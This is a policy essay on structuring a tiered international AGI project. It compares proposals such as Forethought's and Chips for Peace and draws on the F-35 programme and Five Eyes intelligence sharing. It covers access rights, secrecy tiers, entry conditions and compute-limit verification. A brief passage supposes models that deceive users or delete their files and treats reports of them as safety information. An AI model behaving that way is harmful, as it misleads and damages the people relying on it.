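Access alone may not be worth much. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries would also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that could use the technology, and they doubt that a Frontier AI Collaborative would promote development effectively. A charter that offers only an API would therefore most benefit countries that already have good electricity grids and many software engineers.

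### What refusal costs

Forethought's draft would cut uncooperative countries out of all AI-related trade, to make even states that dislike the project keep to minimum safety standards. The draft does not define "AI-related", and the penalty would grow as companies used AI to design and make more of their products. In time it could amount to an embargo on most modern goods. Members would then have to give up that trade as well, and some might refuse if the country was a major customer.

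MAGIC and Chips for Peace rely mainly on controlling access to chips. MAGIC's members would restrict exports of advanced chips, their designs and the equipment for making them, both to non-signatories and to signatories that broke the rules. Chips for Peace would expel members that failed to comply and cut them off from frontier hardware and software. These measures work well only while the members control the supply.

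The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further, because they believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Parties would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could sabotage a country's AI programme or destroy its hardware with military strikes. A party leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. No state can really choose to stay outside the restrictions, so joining mostly affects what help a state gets and whether its views are heard.

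Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, shows how the milder approach might work. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* reports that members get preferred access to advanced chips, frontier AI systems and manufacturing tools, while non-members face tighter export controls. India was absent from the first summit in December 2025 but received an invitation the following month. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the group started with a few countries and that 35 countries signed its declaration on AI opportunity in June. This suggests that preferential access attracts governments, though signing a declaration is a much smaller commitment than giving up frontier training.

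Countries that stay out may also have alternatives. The founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer conditions. A trade ban would be weaker if its targets could buy good enough AI from one another, and the ban might give them a reason to build more AI.

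### What the designs leave blank

Almost none of the designs include a timetable for admitting states. Forethought proposes selling shares in stages but gives no dates. Scher and colleagues describe six stages as one possible path. Other countries might begin to disclose their data centres voluntarily in the second stage and make commitments in the third, and the full treaty would apply in the fourth. None of the stages has a date or a test for when it is complete.

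Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that researchers have also paid little attention to how limits on AI would loosen or end. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke examined set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Finke recommends fixing a period in advance and creating an organisation at the start to specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. Founders who cannot yet agree on entry conditions could similarly set a date by which a named body must propose them.

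Promotion between tiers gets even less attention. In Forethought's plan, a non-member can become a member by buying shares, but no member can become a founder, and the founders keep a separate say over major decisions. A country that joined in the second year would rank below New Zealand, a founder, however much it contributed. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave future seats on the Executive Council to negotiation, and expect them to depend on each country's bargaining power. A government that wanted a seat might decide to build up its AI industry before signing, which their treaty is meant to prevent.

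None of the designs gives a rejected applicant anywhere to appeal. Under Forethought's draft, members can refuse a state or decide that it is no longer in good standing, without having to give reasons or let the state reapply after a set time. It is also unclear what happens if a vote on a country's standing fails to reach the special majority. The country might keep its benefits until enough members vote to remove them, or go without them until enough members approve its standing. The treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a party take a dispute to the Executive Council, but the council initially consists of the United States and China, so they would hear any complaint about either of them.

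The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* let even users that had not signed it send complaints through the Board of Governors to a meeting of the investors, which would consider them and give its views. This right was weak, since the meeting did not have to act on a complaint, but a non-member in good standing would not have even that under Forethought's draft.

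## Dividing development, decisions and access to outputs

Intelsat separated access to outputs from membership, as Forethought proposes to do, but founders can also divide membership itself into separate roles and rights. For example, the Compact could let a state host a data centre without having a vote, or vote without having access to the model weights.

### Eight rights a project can grant separately

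Before granting a right, the core members would want to know what they would give up, whether they could revoke it, and whether the recipient could use it to build a rival system.

| Right | Cost to the core | Can the core withdraw it? | Help towards a rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the systems | Some loss of secrecy | It can send engineers home, but they keep what they learned | A lot, if the state also has chips |
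| Voting | Slower decisions, less control | Only by changing the treaty or expelling the state | Little |
| Hosting data centres | Another site to protect, on foreign soil | It can stop using the site, but may not get the chips back | A lot, if the host seizes the chips |
| Holding weights | Control of its most valuable asset | No | The recipient already has the system |
| Buying chips | Fewer chips for the core | It can stop future sales | Depends on how many |
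| Using models remotely | Computing time, some misuse | Yes, at once | Some |
| Sharing profits | Money | Future payments only | Little, unless the money buys chips |
| Protection from hostile use | A means of coercion | Yes, by breaking the promise | None |

Rights to information are harder to control than rights to hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control, whereas a seller can physically withhold chips from a buyer. An engineer who leaves the project still knows its methods, and a treaty cannot remove that knowledge.

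Some rights are much riskier in combination. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ingredients of advanced AI are of limited use on their own. A country gains little from chips or knowledge of training methods unless it has both. The Compact's associates may buy chips and send engineers to test models, so the core would have good reason to cap their chip purchases. A country with only 10,000 H100 chips would need about eight years to reach Forethought's limit on training runs, but it could still run plenty of models for its hospitals and schools.

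Hosting the computing gives a country some power. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, observes that countries with advanced chips on their territory have legal authority over them and priority in using them, while other countries have to rent. Forethought would put half of the project's computing in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, which leaves none for later members to host.

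Members' votes do not have to be proportional to their investment. In Forethought's proposal, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes and can decide ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as limits on the values built into the models and when to deploy them, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore block a major decision, although the eight other than the United States would each own less than 2 per cent of the project on average. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the separate founders' vote. Without it, the United States could reach two-thirds with support from governments that bought shares later, and the other founders might no longer be able to block major decisions.

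### How remote access stays under the owner's control

Structured access means letting people use a model through a channel that its developer controls. With an API, every request goes to the developer's servers with a code that identifies the customer, so the developer can count requests, charge for them or cap them. In January 2025, Google allowed 50 free requests a day to its Gemini 1.5 Pro model through the API. The developer can also limit how much customers can modify the model's behaviour, and can end a customer's access by cancelling the code.

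None of this works once a developer has released the weights. People can then retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Dennis and colleagues report that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. If someone discovered a serious danger in such a model, its developer could publish a corrected version but could not find and delete all the old copies.

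Renting out computing power is a compromise between offering an API and selling chips. A government could use rented chips to train a model in its own language, and the provider could reduce or end the service at any time. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could also classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is using shared computing to train a high-risk model.

Structured access only partly prevents competition. A customer can train another model on a large model's answers, or ask the large model for help with AI research. The core can watch for both, but some requests for research help will look like ordinary programming. A project worried about rivals would have to limit how much its remote models help AI researchers, including honest ones.

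### Why the core's leverage is the recipient's problem

If the core can cut off a benefit, a recipient has a continuing reason to follow the rules but cannot count on the benefit. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the core will suspend access over an unrelated dispute. The chance of ten uninterrupted years is then only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). With an annual risk of 3 per cent, it is 74 per cent, which is still low for a health service that runs on the core's models.

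The recipient's position also gets worse with time. When it signs, it may still have the engineers to start its own programme. Ten years later, many of them will have left or retired, and its public services will depend on the core. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could then threaten to revoke access unless the dependent country adopted policies it did not want. They also describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions.

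If benefits were irrevocable, a state could accept them and then leave, a problem O'Keefe noted. Each side is asking the other to trust it. A sensible compromise would let the core withdraw benefits for serious breaches but make it slow or difficult to withdraw them for any other reason.

### The F-35's three levels of partner

The United States has already sold different allies different rights in a secret and very expensive technology, the F-35 fighter. It developed the aircraft, then called the Joint Strike Fighter, with eight partner countries. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a review by the US Congress's audit office, sets out what each country paid towards development and what it received.

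| Level | Countries and payments | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of technical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | UK, $2,056 million | 10 | Design, manufacture and support of any version of the aircraft |
| II | Italy, $1,028 million; Netherlands, $800 million | Italy 5, Netherlands 3 | The same for certain versions; the Dutch could also use it for their F-16s |
| III | Turkey, $175 million; Australia, $144 million; Norway, $122 million; Denmark, $110 million; Canada, $100 million | 1 each | Work on the development project only |
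| Outside the partnership | Israel and Singapore, about $50 million each | None | Assessing whether the aircraft met their needs |

The United States paid $28.6 billion, or 86 per cent of the total. Britain helped set the aircraft's requirements and choose the company that would build it, while the Level III countries had no direct vote on requirements. All the partners would get their aircraft ahead of later foreign buyers and could earn a levy on sales to countries outside the partnership.

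The entry prices were negotiable. The Pentagon wanted about $2.5 billion from Britain, but when Britain could not find the money, the Pentagon accepted less in return for concessions on resale and equipment rights. It then lowered the other countries' targets in proportion. The expected cost of development rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion after 1996, and GAO found that the United States had not required its partners to pay any of the increase. But taking part in one phase did not guarantee a place in the next, so the United States could exclude a partner that refused to pay its fair share.

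Many countries chose to buy the F-35 without helping to develop it. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020) gives a projection of 809 foreign sales, a third of them to countries outside the partnership. Japan, which was not a partner, ordered 105 more aircraft and was set to have the largest fleet of any US ally. Canada cancelled its plan to buy 65 aircraft but remained a partner.

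This is fairly good evidence that governments will accept access without a role in development. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a country that buys a fighter has physical possession of it. The aircraft needs foreign parts and software updates, but it does not stop flying on the day of a diplomatic dispute, whereas the host of an AI model can cut off API access that same day.

### Turkey's removal

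Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. The United States removed it from the programme in 2019, after Turkey took delivery of the S-400, a Russian air defence system. Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, reports that Turkish companies had been doing an estimated 6 to 7 per cent of the industrial work and making more than 900 components. Turkey lost its planned fleet and billions of dollars in expected work. Congress then prohibited transferring F-35s to Turkey while it had the S-400.

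Turkey's industrial role protected it very little. One of its main jobs was to be a second source for the centre fuselage, so another company already made the same part. The Pentagon found other suppliers and had largely phased out the Turkish contracts by 2022, about three years after Turkey's removal. Seven years after the removal, Turkey still has no comparable aircraft. It has agreed to buy 20 Eurofighters and is developing its own fighter, the Kaan, but Newdick describes serious difficulties with its development and engine supply. The Netherlands would be much safer in an AGI project, because the Dutch company ASML dominates the supply of the lithography machines that make advanced chips, and nobody could replace it in three years.

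The United States has recently talked about bringing Turkey back. *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America's premier fighter jet?* (McIntyre, 2026) reported in July that President Trump might be willing to lift the ban. On 1 December Trump said Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and the United States would supply the aircraft. *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Turkey's defence minister wants the original 100 aircraft on the original contract terms. But the State Department told Newdick its position had not changed, and as of 3 December nobody had announced where the missiles would go.

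If Turkey does give up the S-400s, the Americans can reasonably argue that their leverage worked. But it would have taken seven years, and the threat of removal did not prevent the purchase. An AGI project could not wait that long, since a frontier training run takes months.

### Whether access is enough

Most governments could not build AGI whether or not they signed a treaty. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A government that cannot afford this has little use for the right to build. It probably cares more about cheap, reliable models for its schools and businesses. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states behind the frontier to join an agreement. Money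 may be even more attractive because a government can spend it on anything.

However, access is an inducement only if states could not get it anyway. AI companies already sell their models in most countries, and Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing could prove redundant if markets spread the technology. A project that offered the same service at the market price would give states nothing for their restraint. If it became the only developer, its offer would be worth a great deal, but partly because it had removed the alternatives. The core would therefore have to offer something clearly better than today's market does, such as lower prices or guaranteed supply.

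The most obvious objection is that countries with only access would depend on the core. This became harder to dismiss in June 2026, when an American order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos. A guarantee of access could help, but a country would still have no say over how the core builds its systems. Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models work best for English speakers, and a country might also dislike how a model treats religion or politics. The F-35 programme let partners pay to add weapons that the standard aircraft would not carry. An AGI project could similarly let countries pay to adapt its models to their languages and laws, within limits set by the core.

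Safety is much harder to vary between members. If the core members train a system they cannot control, countries with discounted API access will suffer along with everyone else. To address this, those countries would need a vote or some power to block the most dangerous steps.

Access is also unlikely to cover military uses. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing AI without the capabilities most relevant to national security, but they expect this to be difficult and perhaps not very beneficial. A country on bad terms with a neighbouring core member could get the project's tutoring software while that neighbour got better missile targeting. The country with only the tutoring software might well decide it needed its own programme.

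The core could share defensive tools. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, think these carry fewer risks than some other benefits, and give the examples of systems that improve cybersecurity or detect new pandemics. But software that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. These tools also would not protect a country from invasion, so a state with a hostile neighbour in the core would still want a military guarantee from someone else.

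### Guarantees against being cut off

Equity gives a state an income that does not depend on using the models. Under Forethought's draft, a vote on a country's standing could end its free share of the profits, so purchased shares would be safer. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay dividends internationally. If the fund kept its shares outside the core's territory, a country that lost its API access could keep receiving dividends. The core would still control the project's prices and costs, so it could keep profits low. Cash paid in advance avoids this problem, and it does little to help a country build a rival as long as the core controls chip sales.

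A guarantee of supply needs a notice period long enough to reflect how quickly the recipient could replace the service. If a country would need four years to restart its own programme, one year's notice would leave it without the service for three years. The charter could allow immediate suspension for a short list of offences, such as an illegal training run or a cyberattack on a member, and require full notice for everything else. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and a government joining an AGI project would want to know in advance whether a similar purchase could lead to immediate suspension.

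The core could also leave the weights of an older model with a neutral body, which would release them to the recipient if the core broke its promise. An older model could keep essential services running without giving the recipient frontier capabilities. The core would have to choose the model carefully, because it could never get the weights back once they were released.

Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the project's data centres, to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once it has AGI. A kill switch helps a country that fears domination but not one that fears losing access, since using it would cut off everyone. It would also have to keep working on American soil after the American government had decided to break the agreement. Sastry and colleagues list a related idea, which is to require several parties' consent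 before a risky training run. The other members could then refuse in advance, which is much less drastic than shutting down a data centre.

The nine founders could control the weights jointly. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that at least six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Cryptographers already know how to split a key in this way. But ordinary chips have to work with decrypted weights when they run the model, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy them. Joint control would therefore also require secure hardware and inspectors from several countries.

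Forethought reserves the switches and the pieces of the weights for founders, but a project could extend them to outer tiers. The Compact could require at least four of its five core states and four of its twelve associates to agree before anyone decrypted a new model for use. The associates could not decrypt the weights by themselves, and they could block a model only if at least nine of them refused.

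## Deciding which secrets each tier may see

The Compact's associates would learn some of its secrets when their engineers tested its models. Intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem since the 1940s, because they want help from many allies but do not trust them all equally. Governments have published some of their intelligence-sharing agreements, but most public knowledge of the outer circles of allies comes from leaks.

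### The Five Eyes and the circles around them

The United States and Britain signed the agreement now known as UKUSA on 5 March 1946 to share signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications). *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a set of declassified papers from the US National Security Agency (NSA), traces this cooperation to the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy each worked with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By NSA's dates, Canada joined the agreement in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Britain sponsored all three, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). The five countries, known as the Five Eyes, have therefore admitted only countries that the founders had already worked with in wartime.

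The revised agreement (NSA, 1955) was also limited to communications intelligence, although the agencies could exchange other material if it was technically useful and did not harm national interests.

NSA calls the other four members "Second Parties". Third parties are agencies in other countries that share intelligence on more limited terms. Most of what the public knows about them comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018) uses these documents to describe SIGINT Seniors Europe, a group that began in 1982 with nine members and grew to 14 after the September 2001 attacks. A leaked text hosted by the digital-rights group EFF (2014) names the nine third parties in this "Fourteen Eyes" group as Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

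The evidence for a "Nine Eyes" group is thinner. Newspapers reported in 2013 that it consisted of the Five Eyes plus Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway, but little has emerged about what it does.

### Markings, consent and clearances

An agency that shares a document has to control who else reads it, so American documents carry a release marking. For example, "REL TO USA, FVEY" permits release to the Five Eyes, and "NOFORN" forbids release to any foreign national.

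The third party rule bars a recipient from passing information on without the originator's consent. The American marking ORCON ("originator controlled") applies the same idea inside the US government, so an agency has to ask before circulating another agency's report. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* finds the third party rule in a British-American security agreement of 1961 and criticises it as an obstacle to oversight. A parliament or court that wants to examine shared intelligence may count as a third party.

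This rule would work badly in a joint AGI project. An intercepted phone call usually has one originator, but engineers from all five core states might have developed a training method together. If each state could forbid the method's release, any one of them could stop the others from warning an associate about a dangerous model. The founders could avoid this by treating the project as the originator and agreeing in advance what each tier receives. Urgent safety warnings should not need anyone's consent.

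Sharing also requires each side to trust the other's staff. An appendix to the British-American agreement, published by NSA (1953), let each government write its own security rules if they met common minimum standards, and required each to send its rules to the other. Modern agreements work similarly. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a paper on what governments should tell one another about new AI models, describes how the EU and Britain match their classification levels and give access only to people with security clearance.

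Belfield would avoid much of this matching by putting the project's computing clusters in the United States and having American security agencies vet everyone. Vetting can cover a person's finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, and cleared staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad. Vetting could also deprive the project of many good researchers. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a double-digit percentage of researchers at AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a clearance. Some of those turned away would probably work for the project's rivals.

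### Sharing by subject

The outer intelligence circles mostly share material on agreed subjects. The Fourteen Eyes concentrated on the Soviet military during the Cold War and later on terrorism, and had a separate system for intelligence about Afghanistan. In 2005, the NSA set up a Pacific group to work on terrorism, whose founding members were the Five Eyes, South Korea, Singapore and Thailand. France and India had joined by 2013. Such arrangements can teach a country a great deal about terrorism without showing it what the Five Eyes know about other subjects.

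A member may leak the secrets it is given. After the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, India began leaking top-secret material from NSA, and an NSA officer complained that "at times it seemed a daily occurrence". When warnings and meetings did not satisfy NSA, it gave India less top-secret information, but India stayed in the group. An advantage of tiers is that a project can reduce a member's access without expelling it. Reducing access does not undo earlier leaks, though, and a leaked training method could help a rival for much longer than a leaked recording of a phone call about one attack.

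AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, also divides its work by subject. Pillar I helps Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers joint work on other advanced military technology (Squire Patton Boggs, *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*). The three governments have considered other partners only for Pillar II. In 2024 they said they were considering working with Japan on it (United States Studies Centre, *Most Australians agree with expanding AUKUS to include Japan*). The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II* (2025) contains advice to ministers on whether New Zealand might take part.

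For years, AUKUS Pillar II had little for invited partners to work on. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* called the invitations premature, partly because the three governments had taken three years to decide how to fund the work. They announced their first signature project, on equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, only in May 2026, and the Australian Department of Defence (2026) expects deliveries to start in 2027. An AGI project could make the same mistake by inviting associates to join "safety research" before it had any for them to do.

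### How a member's access can shrink

Full members can lose access too. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship because Washington would not reveal whether it carried nuclear weapons, and the United States then cut back the intelligence it shared with New Zealand. *New Zealand's Five Eyes hesitance is naive at best, dangerous at worst*, an opinion piece in The Canberra Times, says Washington "severed" intelligence ties. That is probably too strong, since New Zealand remained in Five Eyes. The piece estimates that the United States supplied about 75 per cent of the intelligence the partners shared, and says the cut immediately affected New Zealand's dealings with all of them. Presumably the other three could not pass on reports that contained American material.

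More recently, New Zealand faced losing access to Five Eyes information over Arcadia, a new network that the members' armed forces will use to share it. Members have to sign a funding agreement to use the network. In an April 2026 briefing, released in New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA-2026-5861* (2026), officers warned that if the country did not sign, it would be "effectively cut off from future FVEY information exchange" and risked becoming a "lower trust, lower influence partner". The officers wanted New Zealand to sign and may have exaggerated. New Zealand had joined by July, according to Otago Daily Times' *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026).

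Canada's position has also become less comfortable. The Washington Post's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026) reported in November that the US defence secretary had restricted contacts with Canada's armed forces. The Pentagon said this would not affect intelligence sharing, and a Republican senator said the memo mainly discouraged informal and social events. But an unnamed official from a Five Eyes country told the newspaper that the United States had been sharing less over the past year "across a number of platforms". Days later, the Pentagon accused Canada of not being "a credible partner", according to Cook's *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon Blasts Canada After ‘Secret Memo’* (2026).

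One anonymous official is weak evidence of a general decline. Even so, a member's legal status is clearly a poor guide to how much information it receives. An AGI project's charter should list what members of each tier must receive, and by when, so that they can at least tell when the core is withholding something.

### Why there is no sixth Eye

The Five Eyes have not added a member since 1956, although other countries have sought closer ties. According to press reports, France and the United States discussed a no-spy agreement around 2010. Germany asked for one in 2013, after learning that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but neither country got one.

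Japan has been more hesitant. According to The Intercept, it declined to join the Pacific group in 2007 because it thought the risk of its participation becoming public was too high. It has since tried to improve its security. A law that took effect in 2025 extended security clearances to more people in private companies. *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII. Here’s why* (Yeung and Asada, 2026) reports on a new central intelligence body, which *The Implications of Japan’s New National Intelligence Bureau* (Martin, 2026) calls an early step that could lead to closer cooperation with the United States and others. The foreign ministry also plans to adopt secrecy criteria modelled on those of the Five Eyes, according to a Nikkei report relayed in Govorit Moskva's *В МИДе Японии введут критерии секретности по образцу альянса «Пять глаз»*. It will let fewer staff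 see secrets, keep those secrets in fewer rooms and spend about $92.5 million on secure communications in 2027. Nobody appears to have promised Japan membership in return.

The members' reasons for staying at five are mostly secret, but some are easy to guess. They can already get much of what they want from other countries by sharing on particular subjects, so a sixth full member might add little. They also have decades of common rules and systems that a newcomer would have to adopt.

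Every extra member also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each government that holds a secret has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. If only the Compact's five core states hold it, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10 per cent. Adding the 12 associates raises this to 29 per cent, and adding the 20 observers as well raises it to 53 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, but the risk rises with membership whatever the figure, while the benefit of each new member may shrink.

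This is a bad sign for associates who hope to join the core. Secrecy gives the core a respectable reason to refuse them forever, and outsiders cannot check whether it is genuine. It also complicates Forethought's plan, whose nine founders include Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would have to trust those four with more than it has apparently been willing to share with them in 80 years of intelligence work.

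### Sorting an AGI project's secrets

An AGI project could let some information travel much further than the rest. This is one way for the Compact to divide it:

| Secret | Who could receive it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Core only | The core cannot recall a leaked copy |
| Training methods | Core only | A state with enough chips could build a rival system |
| Full evaluation results | Associates | Rivals learn which abilities are within reach |
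| Summaries of evaluation results | Observers, before the core puts a model to use | The core could leave out bad news |
| Detailed reports of break-ins | Core, and any associate whose data centre was involved | Thieves learn where security is weak |
| Reports of models misbehaving | Every tier | Some users may copy the misuse |
| Flaws in the project's own security | The people who have to fix them | An attacker could use them to steal the weights |
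| Flaws that the models find in other software | The software's maker at once, and everyone after a fix | Attackers may use a flaw before users install the fix |

The weights are the easiest secret to classify. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that theft of the weights by a rival superpower is worrying, but that releasing them publicly may be far worse if the model could help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. On that view, a friendly government that guards the weights carelessly could be more dangerous than a hostile one that steals a copy and keeps it secret.

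Training methods deserve nearly as much protection as model weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that these methods could let others train powerful models with fewer resources, and that protecting them has probably received less attention than protecting weights. If a leaked method halved the computation needed for a given ability, a state could stay under Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and still build a model that used to need twice as much. The core can split and encrypt weights, but it can't do that to methods engineers remember. Associates' engineers should therefore test finished models without seeing how the core trained them, even though this will make some faults harder to find.

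Evaluation results are harder to assign to a tier. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about the government institutes that test AI models, lists pre-release results among the information that needs high trust. A leak could help a company's competitors and make companies less willing to cooperate with the institutes. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* suggests that institutes could share only information that others can act on. For example, the Compact could tell observers that a new model helps beginners make a dangerous virus, and which precautions to take, without sharing the test questions or the model's answers.

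Observers need this information before the core starts using the model so that they can object in time. They would also have to trust the core's summary. Associates could help, since their engineers would have seen the full results and could tell the observers whether the summary was fair.

For incident reports, the level of detail matters most. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* warns that a detailed account of a cyberattack on an AI company could expose its weaknesses and make its models more likely to be stolen, but says a less detailed version could go to more countries. If a model has deceived its users or deleted their files, however, every state with API access needs to know quickly, because it may be running the same model in its hospitals.

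Security flaws in other people's software are the most awkward case. Cyber agencies outside the United States already want frontier models for defence, and New Zealand's NCSC says in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* that it is using them to understand the risks. The Compact's models might find thousands of flaws in software that every country uses. Its core states would be tempted to keep some of them secret for spying or sabotage, which would make any promise to respect other countries' sovereignty hard to believe. A rule requiring the project to report each flaw to the software's maker within, say, a week would deprive the core states of some intelligence, but it would protect states in every tier.

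## Writing entry conditions that can be checked

The Compact will want a state to meet some conditions before trusting it with chips, secrets or income. Some can concern the state's conduct, such as carrying out no frontier training runs outside the project. Others can concern its capacity, such as whether it can guard model weights or make AI companies obey a regulator. Conditions can also concern its political character, usually whether it is a democracy or an ally. A candidate needs to know in advance what counts as meeting the conditions, and the core needs some way to tell whether the candidate has met them.

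### Which conditions leave the core free to refuse

| Condition | Kind | Can an inspector check it? | Can a state meet it alone? | Core's room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside training run above 10²⁷ FLOP | Conduct | Mostly | Yes | Little |
| No "aggressive action" against members | Conduct | Only if the charter lists the actions | Only if it knows what counts | A lot |
| Weights safe from criminal gangs | Capacity | Partly | Yes, with money and help | Some |
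| A working AI regulator | Capacity | Partly | Yes, over several years | Some |
| Democratic government | Political character | Only as a matter of judgement | Yes, but rarely for the sake of a treaty | A lot |
| Alliance with the founders | Political character | Easily | No | Complete |

Alliance is the easiest of these conditions to check, since anyone can look up which countries have signed defence treaties with each other. But a country cannot become an ally unless the existing allies agree, so this condition lets the core refuse any candidate. A condition limits the core only if inspectors can check it and a candidate can meet it without the core's permission.

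Some conditions on conduct are almost as loose. Forethought's draft treaty bans "other aggressive action", which a hostile majority could interpret to include a naval exercise or a trade embargo. The charter could instead list the actions that matter to the project, such as hacking its data centres.

Finke finds that conditions for relaxing limits on AI generally involve a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability, and entry conditions have the same problem. The founders want to know whether a state's AI programme threatens them, but they and China would never agree on the answer. A limit in FLOP is a crude measure of danger, but two hostile governments can agree on what it means.

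Regulatory capacity can be checked only in part. Belfield proposed that states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. An inspector can easily confirm that a law exists and that an office has staff, but it is much harder to know whether the office would stop a national champion from releasing a dangerous model, at least until the situation arises. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. If the Compact required a regulator that was good at both, many countries would probably fail at first, including some that pose no danger.

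There are reasonable arguments for political conditions. A core that sells chips to an authoritarian government may be helping it spy on its citizens. The EU requires candidates to have stable democratic institutions, but those candidates will share a parliament and courts with existing members, and states in the Compact's outer tier would not. A democracy test for the outer tier would also exclude some of the states whose training runs worry the core most, China above all, and those are the states whose promises the core most needs.

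### Checking a compute limit

Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is generous. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/250 of that limit. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, and only four of them specify a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A high limit is easier to police because only an enormous installation could exceed it.

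An H100-class chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so reaching the limit of 10²⁷ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days. A developer could do this with roughly 290,000 chips in 100 days. At about one kilowatt per chip, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, the site would draw around 290 megawatts. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years, and its model would be far out of date by then.

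To show that it is keeping to the limit, a state would first declare the address, owner, power supply and number of chips of each of its data centres. The declaration should cover sites far smaller than a forbidden run would need, perhaps down to 1,000 chips, so that it also shows the country's total computing power.

Inspectors could check a country's declaration against a chip registry. Every advanced chip would have an identifying number, and its maker and each later owner would report any transfer. This is practical because TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the special memory they need. If the registry shows 40,000 chips going to a country that has declared 25,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 15,000.

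Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start immediately, because this requires access rather than new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and also puts physical inspection in the closest group.

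A very large data centre could pass 10²⁷ operations within a year just by answering customers' requests, so inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use. Counting chips does not show which is happening. In one method, called compute accounting, the operator logs every job, and inspectors check that the logged jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours. They can rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match, although Scher and Thiergart note that this requires a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors keep a coded, time-stamped record of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would then have to show, on request, that its declared jobs matched that traffic.

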